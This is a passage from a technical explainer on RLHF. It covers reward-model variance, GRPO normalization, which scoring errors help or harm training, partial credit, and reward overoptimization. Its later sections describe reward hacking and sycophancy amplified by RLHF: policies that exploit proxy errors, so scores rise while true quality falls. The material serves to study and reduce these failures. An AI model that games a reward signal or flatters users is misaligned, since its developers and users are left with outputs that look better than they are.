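| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The combination of variance and accuracy on both kinds of responses, shown in the last row, best predicts the gain in gold reward. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy raises the reward model's score, and accuracy affects how much of that increase carries over to the gold reward.

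The negative correlations for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general pattern. They depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues say that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that distinguishes them comes from the sixth model and the gold reward. The 0.98 is also partly a result of how the gain is measured. A reward model with wider gaps shows a larger gain for the same change in the policy, so the gain in gold reward is a fairer test.

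On that test, the result was weaker when the team repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in gold reward | Variance with accuracy, and gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
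| Pythia-1B, another normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

All of these figures are rough because each experiment used so few reward models. In the third row, the five trained models had very similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little difference to correlate with true improvement. Variance alone is a modest predictor of true improvement, and combining it with accuracy usually gives a much better prediction.

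### Where the argument is limited

Both theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and with two responses per prompt the estimate is very noisy. Theorem 2 also assumes a tabular policy, in which learning about one prompt has no effect on any other. A real language model generalizes, so learning from other prompts can improve it on a prompt where the scores barely differ. The experiments suggest that the main effect holds without these simplifications, but they don't test the exponents in the bounds.

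High variance helps mainly by speeding up training. The main runs lasted six short epochs, or three passes through the prompts. Razin and colleagues report that in longer runs, the gold reward levels off sooner when the policy is trained on a proxy than when it is trained on the gold reward itself, and may decline as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer planning a short run can therefore accept some inaccuracy in exchange for more widely spaced scores, but the trade gets worse as the run gets longer.

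Theorem 1 uses the variance at the start of training, but the variance can change as training continues. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can concentrate on mediocre responses and stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. Once nearly all its responses are equally mediocre, their scores barely vary, even if the initial variance was high. The next section covers which scoring errors cause this and which prevent it.

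### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so comparing the raw variances of two reward models is not very informative unless their scores are on a common scale. Multiplying the scores by a large number may therefore also be an easy fix for slow training.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant mostly doesn't help. It enlarges the noise in the gradient estimate by the same factor as the signal, and when Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, the trends stayed the same. Their optimizer, Adam, also divides updates by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform change of scale. The remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty. Maximizing c · r − β · KL leads to the same policy as maximizing r − (β/c) · KL, so multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect on the final policy as cutting β to a tenth.

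Multiplying every score by the same number also can't fix a spread that is uneven across prompts. For the low-variance model in the Pythia experiment, the team shrank the scores on only half the prompts, which left those prompts with almost no influence compared with the others. If they had shrunk the scores on all the prompts, their normalization would have undone the change. The experiment therefore partly tests what happens when a reward model gives no useful signal on half the training prompts. Varying that share and the shrinking factor didn't significantly change the trends.

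The choice of normalization also affects what a comparison measures. For the last row of the table of repeat experiments, the team divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, instead of by the standard deviation across all prompts together. This gives every model the same average variance, so Theorem 1 no longer predicts that one should be slower than another. The correlations in that row use variances measured on the original scale. These still correlated strongly with the gain in training reward, but only weakly with the gain in gold reward.

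Another approach is to change the spacing of the scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that spreads out the scores of a group of responses to get the highest possible variance without changing the average, reversing any ranking or leaving a fixed range. Each new score is the top of the range, the bottom of the range or one shared value in between. For four equally likely responses with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and a range from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075.

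Yang and colleagues report that adding this step to GRPO made training significantly more efficient. They also think it helps explain why GRPO works well with rewards that are simply right or wrong, since such rewards already lie at the two ends of their range. However, the method discards some information. In the example, the best two responses now have the same score, so training no longer favors the first over the second. The method also widens gaps between scores whether or not they reflect real differences in quality.

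### Does GRPO remove the problem?

GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. With two responses, a gap of 1.0 and a gap of 0.1 both become pushes of +1 and −1, so the tenfold difference in the earlier example disappears. Theorem 1 describes the ordinary gradient of the RLHF objective and doesn't directly cover GRPO's update.

The division works well if the small gaps are accurate, but learned scores contain errors. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If two responses truly differ by 1.0, the errors almost never reverse their order. If they differ by 0.1, the errors reverse it 24% of the time. A reversed pair would usually cause only a small push in the wrong direction, but the division makes that push as large as the one from a pair with an obvious difference.

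*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training AI agents, shows that for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. If the variance falls to a tenth, the minimum squared error grows tenfold, unless the policy generates more responses to average over.

Experiments with learned rewards give similar results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division while training on a Bradley–Terry-style reward, and the responses improved in both quality and variety. When the reward was sparse and free of noise, the division made little difference. In image generation, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes two popular reward models that give almost identical scores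 to different images for the same prompt. It argues that the division turns these trivial score differences into strong training signals, so the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

There is also a case for keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt, and proves that under certain assumptions it makes training converge faster than plain REINFORCE. On the GSM8K and MATH math problems, the benefit was largest and most consistent in the middle of training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Removing the division barely changed average accuracy (from 30.2% to 29.3%), but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to 0%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found hardly any effect in short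 GSM8K runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. A variant without the division or GRPO's length normalization reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method.

The math results are consistent with those for learned rewards. When a program checks the answer, a small spread usually means that nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, and the few exceptions are informative. When a learned model gives the scores, a small spread may be almost entirely error. With GRPO, the size of the gaps therefore matters less and their accuracy matters more.

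Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but only with four public reward models, which differ in much more than variance. The model with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest gain in its own score for all three policies tested. It was also the least accurate on those policies' responses, and it never produced the largest gain in gold reward. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in gold reward (0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). For the two Llama policies, the differences in gold reward were mostly no larger than the variation between runs.

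These runs can't show whether the division removes the effect of low variance, because they don't include the perfectly accurate, low-variance model from the main experiment. That model's scores are exact scaled-down copies of the gold scores, so the division would almost completely undo the scaling, and GRPO should train the policy about as fast as it would on the gold reward.

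## Which scoring errors harm training, and which do not?

Some scoring errors slow training or steer it toward bad responses, others make almost no difference, and a few speed it up. Ranking accuracy doesn't distinguish between them because it counts every misordered comparison equally. Shang and colleagues classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the rise in true quality under policy gradient training. They count any difference between a response's score and its true reward as an error. An error's category depends on the starting policy as well as the reward model.

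### How a score changes a response's probability

The classification starts from a simple kind of policy, the linear softmax policy. Each response y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), called its features, and its logit is the inner product of those features with the policy's adjustable parameters. If V is the policy's current average score, the advantage of a response is A(y) = r(y) − V. Following the exact gradient of the average score changes the logit of y at the rate

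sum over all responses z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

If the features are orthonormal, the inner product is 1 for a response with itself and 0 for two different responses. The rate then reduces to π(y) · A(y), the expression given earlier for a tabular policy. A response's logit grows only if its score is above average, and it grows in proportion to the response's current probability. The logit of a common response with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than that of a rare response with a large advantage.

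Take a prompt with three possible responses. The average reward at the start is 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.205, which gives these values:

| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.60 | −0.205 | −0.123 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.295 | 0.115 |
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.795 | 0.008 |

At first, the mediocre response's logit grows about 14 times as fast as the best one's, and the best response also gains a little probability because the bad one is losing so much. But if training keeps following these equations, the mediocre response rises to about 99% probability while the best one falls to about 0.3%, and the policy stalls there for a long time.

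Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of 0. The average score drops to 0.01, and only the best response scores above it. The best response's logit grows at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, while the other two logits shrink. The best response reaches a probability of 50% roughly ten times sooner than with the true rewards.

The faulty scores train the policy faster than the true rewards, even though they do worse on the measures in the previous sections. They put only two of the three pairs in the right order, and their reward variance at the start is 0.0099, against 0.0655 for the true rewards. But the variance of the true rewards collapses once the policy mostly produces the mediocre response, which slows training.

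### Errors that make little difference

An error is usually harmless if the response's score stays below the policy's starting average. Exact gradient training never lowers the average score, so the response stays below average and its own term in the equation keeps lowering its logit. In the example, increasing the bad response's score from 0 to 0.1 raises the average to 0.265, and the response's logit still falls.

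Scoring a good response too low can harm training. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a length reward that did this. On prompts where the length rule applied, a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned 0. If half of the correct answers are short, the average score is 0.75 times the share of correct answers. Once more than two thirds of the answers are correct, the average exceeds 0.5, so the longer correct answers score below average. *Think Twice* explains that training then makes them less likely, however valid their reasoning. While the prompt was still hard, 0.5 was above average, so training encouraged those same answers.

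Errors on improbable responses are also harmless, at least for a while. One reason is that the policy rarely samples these responses, so it rarely learns from their scores. Shang and colleagues prove that the same holds with exact gradients, which include every response, because each response's contribution is multiplied by its probability. For any chosen training time, if two reward functions differ only on responses that are rare enough at the start, the policies trained on them stay close until then.

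The maximum permitted probability of these responses shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. In the three-response case with the mediocre response scored 0, the best response starts at 1% probability and still takes over eventually. A bad response that wrongly received the top score would also take over.

### Why mediocre responses can trap a policy

The main theorem compares two training runs from the same starting policy. One uses the true reward, and the other uses a copy that gives a mediocre response the lowest score of any response. Let p be the starting probability of the best response. To come within a chosen distance of the best reward, the run with the true reward needs time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), while the run with the altered copy needs time at most proportional to p^(−1). The gap grows without limit as p approaches zero.

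The proof assumes a single prompt, a linear softmax policy with orthonormal features, exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps, and no KL penalty. It also assumes that one response is best, one is mediocre with a positive reward, and the rest are equally bad, with rewards of zero or less.

The conditions on the starting policy are strict. The bad responses together can have at most 10% of the probability and the best response less than 1.4%, so the mediocre response must start with more than 88%. The three-response case doesn't meet these conditions, although its policy stalls in the same way. The guaranteed ratio between the two times also grows slowly, as p^(−1/13), so p must shrink by a factor of 10 trillion for that ratio to rise tenfold. The guaranteed ratio is only a lower bound, and the actual delay can be much longer.

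Shang and colleagues also simulated less extreme starting policies. Of five possible responses, the best had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and the other three had −1. The mediocre response started with a probability of 50% and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%. Training on the true reward stalled near the mediocre response, and the stall lasted longer when the best response started with a lower probability. When the mediocre response was scored −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best one. The pattern was similar when the updates came from sampled responses instead of exact gradients.

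A real language model shares its parameters across responses, so learning one response changes the probability of others. If the features of the best and mediocre responses have a negative inner product, making the mediocre one more likely makes the best one less likely. The stall then lasts longer and can be permanent. If the inner product is positive, progress toward the mediocre response can also make the best one more likely. When the two are similar enough, scoring the mediocre response low stops the policy from ever concentrating on the best one, so an otherwise beneficial error becomes harmful. To use beneficial errors deliberately, a developer would have to know which responses are mediocre, how common the better ones are, and how closely the two are related.

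The harm from a scoring error also depends on the training algorithm. Researchers have known since 2020 that training can get stuck on mediocre responses, a problem that *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the "gravity well". In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each term of the update by a gate that depends on the response's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, which is high for rare responses. In a limiting version of the method, the time needed to leave a poor response grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. This guarantee covers simple one-step problems, and the neural-network test used images of handwritten digits, so the benefit for language models is still unknown.

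Completely random rewards show the same dependence. Their expected policy gradient is zero because every policy earns the same reward on average, yet training on them improves math benchmark scores for some combinations of base model and algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that algorithms that follow the policy gradient closely, such as RLOO, behaved as the theory predicts.

### Errors that do harm

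The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Raising the score then lowers true quality, which is known as reward hacking. The next section covers how far a policy can be trained before this happens.

A bad response can also harm training without outscoring the best one, if it scores above the policy's starting average and is more common than the best response. Suppose the response scored 0.5 in the example is really worth 0. The best response still has the highest score, so the policy will eventually favor it, but it will first produce the worthless one for a long time. Best-of-N sampling would avoid this delay.

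### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Standard accuracy requires the preferred response to outscore every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts a comparison as correct if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt:

highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score)

The average is over ten responses sampled from the starting policy. If the preferred response scores 0.3, the rejected one scores 0.4 and the policy's responses average 0.6, the misordering no longer counts as an error, because training would make both responses less likely. The misordering would still count if the average were 0.2.

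Harm-aware accuracy can miss a harmful error. If the reward model scores an excellent preferred response below average, training suppresses that response, but the measure counts the comparison as correct. Preference labels don't show how good the preferred response is, so the measure can't exclude such cases.

To test the measure, the team trained four policies with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the gold reward was ArmoRM. The table below gives the Spearman correlation between each accuracy measure and the gain in gold reward, calculated from the published results for each reward model. The last two columns show how much of the largest available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

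| Policy | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, standard | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The adjustment helped with both Llama models but not with the other two. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical for every reward model, probably because the untuned base model's responses scored so low that hardly any rejected response scored below their average. All the correlations are weak, and with only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.3 can easily arise by chance.

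A reward model can score well on both accuracy and harm-aware accuracy and still make a policy worse. InternLM2-1.8B ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, more than several other reward models. It produced the largest gain for OLMo (0.28), but it lowered the gold reward by 1.9 for the smaller Llama model and by 1.0 for Qwen. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's only 0.9% of the time. Yet InternLM2-1.8B's harm-aware accuracy with that Llama model was 85.0%, the same as for a reward model that improved the policy.

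Another variant gave more weight to comparisons between responses the policy was likely to write. This didn't help consistently, even though errors on improbable responses should matter less. The choice of prompts mattered more. Both standard and harm-aware accuracy predicted the gains much less accurately when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

### When partial credit slows learning

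The same reasoning applies to verifiable rewards. A program can often detect a partly correct response, such as code that passes some of its tests, and the developer must decide whether to reward it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, because a pass-or-fail reward gives no direction when every attempt fails. But if only a fully correct response is useful, partial credit is a scoring error that gives a mediocre score to a bad response. The three-response case then describes a task with two requirements, where a response earns 0.5 for each one it meets.

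Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added the same pair of constraints to each of 4,000 prompts and compared a reward of 0.5 points per constraint with a binary reward that gave 1 point only for meeting both. One pair, whose constraints differed in difficulty, required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The policy learned only the easier constraint with partial credit but could learn both with the binary reward. The other pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The policy initially met these two constraints about equally often, and both rewards worked well. Experiments with Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

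The binary reward was less reliable than this comparison suggests. On the unequal pair, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither constraint. The team sampled 96 responses per prompt. If one response in 1,000 met both constraints, a group of 96 would contain a success only 9% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from the other groups. Unequal difficulty didn't always cause a stall under partial credit. With some other pairs, the policy learned both constraints quickly, even where the binary reward failed.

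Partial credit can be useful as a first stage of training when the policy almost never succeeds fully. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. A binary reward alone produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

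Partial credit can also work without a switch. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model learned to repair the annotations needed to formally prove a program correct. At the start, only 3.1% of its repairs passed verification, so nearly all of the early signal came from credit for individual proof obligations. The pass rate rose to 68.8%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that dense, accurate rewards led a model to combine partial reasoning steps into new valid solutions, after training with binary rewards had stalled.

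The theory suggests that the difference depends on whether meeting one requirement helps with the others. Proving one obligation probably takes much the same skills as proving the rest, so progress on partial solutions also makes full ones more likely. But starting a response with a verb does little to help a model put its words in alphabetical order. Partial credit is therefore most likely to slow learning when the policy already meets the easy requirements often, meeting them doesn't help with the hard ones, and the policy produces full solutions often enough to learn from a binary reward.

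*Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that giving partial credit for generated code by counting passed tests biases the reward, because tests differ in difficulty. If nine of ten tests are easy, a program that passes only those earns 0.9, and passing the hard one adds just 0.1. The paper's method, VeRPO, instead weights tests by difficulty.

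## How hard can a policy be optimized before results get worse?

There is no universal limit. In experiments that measure true quality with a gold reward, quality typically rises and then falls as optimization continues, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The peak comes later when the reward model is larger or has learned from more comparisons. Developers usually track optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy, but the value at which results start to get worse can differ between runs.

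### How optimization selects for mistakes

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimization favors high scores whatever their cause, so it also selects for responses the reward model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A policy has three possible responses with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model bases 60% of its score on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model looks reliable at first, since it ranks the two common responses correctly and the overrated one is rare. The table applies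 the exact solution of the RLHF objective to these scores, with weaker and weaker KL penalties:

| KL coefficient β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of overrated response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, which is a real improvement. Stronger optimization shifts probability to the overrated response. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the results start getting worse.

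*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to flaws such as flattering the user. If a flaw is overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring responses, stronger optimization makes it more common, with both best-of-N sampling and KL-regularized training. The trend can reverse if rare responses with extremely high scores come to dominate.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in the gold-reward experiments described earlier. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root behaves more like a distance. Shifting a normal distribution by two standard deviations instead of one raises the KL divergence from 0.5 to 2 nats but only doubles its square root.

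Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α is how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

The RL curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, so log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain there is 1.36. The gain falls to 1.23 at 16 nats and to zero at about 55 nats. The peak's location is very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowered β to 0.4, the peak would move to 20 nats, although the gain there would be only about a third larger.

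For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β). N = 16 corresponds to about 1.84 nats by the KL formula given earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it at N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't describe the very start of training.

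The experiments also tested what moves the peak:

- **Reward model size.** Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold reward for other sizes. For RL, one value of α fitted all sizes.
- **Preference data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants didn't follow a clean trend.
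- **Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

However, KL divergence can't be used to compare different methods. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and also to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase the KL divergence without affecting the gold reward or the proxy score. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a higher peak.

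Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in gold reward after the peak to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they would only slow the rise in gold reward.

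The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower 360 steps later, even though the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### How much optimization the data can support

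Gao and colleagues' formulas treat the reward model as given. Aouad and colleagues instead ask how much true improvement a set of M comparisons can support when the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√(min{log M, K})

The limit is the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Extra optimization therefore soon stops helping when there are few comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the KL budget is tight.

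The theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The upper bound has two parts, one for the KL budget and one for the data.

For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

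for every positive number t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore requires at least four times the KL divergence. This matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. Even a flawless reward model could only identify the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. If a share p of them do, there are about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The exact bound has 1 + 2pM inside the logarithm. The gain therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset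 and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound, even when the labels are noisy.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8. If the KL budget is large enough, this raises the attainable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The KL budget needed to use the data also doubles. The 41% figure ignores the constants in the bound, which can matter. For example, if only 1% of the compared responses suit a given prompt, the same increase in data raises the upper bound by about 80%.

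To test the law, the team trained reward models of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of the gold-labeled comparisons described earlier, and tested each model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they found the amount of optimization that gave the highest gold reward and checked how this peak changed with M.

A formula of the form a + b√(log M) explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in the peak, depending on the setting. Replacing √(log M) with √M explained only 72% to 80%, and M explained even less. The logarithmic trend also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The need for the square root is less certain. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M in the tests without label noise, but for the smallest, the two fitted about equally well.

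The fit is impressive given how unrealistic the theory is. In the theory, a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalizes to new prompts. Gold scores for the four prompts that the team examined in detail weren't normally distributed either. The experiment leaves several questions open:

- The number of comparisons per prompt stayed at 300, so M grew only through new prompts, from 2 to 1,000. The results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do.
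- A million comparisons is more than three times the largest dataset tested, so the 41% is an extrapolation. The fitted formula also includes the constant a, which changes the percentage.
- The team didn't train any policies. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of the starting policy's samples that approximates the exact solution of the RLHF objective. With 8,192 samples, best-of-N reaches only about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

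The law also describes a ceiling on the gain, but it doesn't by itself predict that quality will fall. In the theory, quality would level off with a reward model that makes the best use of the data. For quality to fall, the reward model must be confidently wrong about some responses.

### What a KL penalty does and does not prevent

A KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model is more likely to score reliably, but it doesn't correct the scores. In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

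Later evidence is more favorable to safeguards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned several methods separately for each model size. Training without a safeguard usually improved only modestly on the SFT model, and training with a KL penalty did better. Gradient regularization, which discourages solutions where small parameter changes have large effects, did best in most cases. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest with weak reward models.

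*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) explains mathematically why the KL penalty offers only limited protection. The objective a developer measures during training differs from the objective under the true reward for three reasons: the number of prompts and responses is limited, the reward model makes errors, and the KL penalty is computed with approximations.

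The second source is the one behind overoptimization. The same KL penalty appears in both objectives, so it cancels out, leaving only the reward model's average error on the policy's current responses. This satisfies

average error ≤ C · √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it was trained on. C measures how far the current policy's responses have shifted from that distribution. To calculate C, divide each response's current probability by its probability in the training distribution, average the squares of these ratios over the training distribution, and take the square root. If nothing has changed, C is 1.

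C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the reward model's only mistake is giving a score of 1 to a worthless kind of response that makes up one in a million of its training responses. √L is then 0.001, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem. If the policy starts producing such responses 10% of the time, its KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, but C is about 100. The average error is then 0.1, as large as the bound allows.

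*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more extreme version. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty with almost no gain in true quality. It does this by giving a little probability to responses with enormous errors, which adds little KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy under the penalty does improve true quality. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on the reward model's worst errors as well as its typical ones.

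Clipping can weaken the penalty further. Training code estimates the KL divergence from the log ratio of each sampled response's new and old probabilities, and often clips this log ratio at a threshold τ to reduce noise. With τ = 5, a response that has become a million times as likely gets the same penalty as one that has become 148 times as likely. Tang and colleagues show that taking more samples doesn't reduce the bias from clipping, because clipping changes the objective itself.

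Their bound also suggests how to choose τ. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the best threshold clips the most extreme 4% of log ratios. With 1,000 prompts, it clips 14%, because noise is then the bigger problem. Choosing τ this way balances noise against bias in the KL estimate, but it does not correct errors in the reward model.

In practice, results can also get worse while the KL reading stays low. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL value stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged value may understate the total divergence, since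 GRPO code often logs an average per token. If so here, 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. A KL threshold from one study therefore can't be applied to another unless both calculate the divergence the same way.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods can also be overoptimized, even though they don't use a separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL coefficients each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

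For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL constraints, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The 2022 formula for RL fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than any exact formula.

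The implicit reward in these methods is the KL coefficient times the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The training data constrain this reward only for the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy makes A and B equally likely. One label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B stay equally likely, whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives nearly all the probability to C. Rafailov and colleagues observed similar drift in a toy model trained on a single preference pair, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

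*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimization in DPO is a different problem from over-optimization in RL, because DPO overfits a fixed dataset while RL explores new responses and finds ones that the reward model overrates. In its experiments, DPO beat a badly overoptimized PPO run but lost to RL with a safeguard against unfamiliar responses. The distinction affects the choice of remedy because a better reward model can't help DPO, which doesn't use one. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead reweights the DPO training data. A later section covers this approach for reward models.

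### When training favors the grader's preferences

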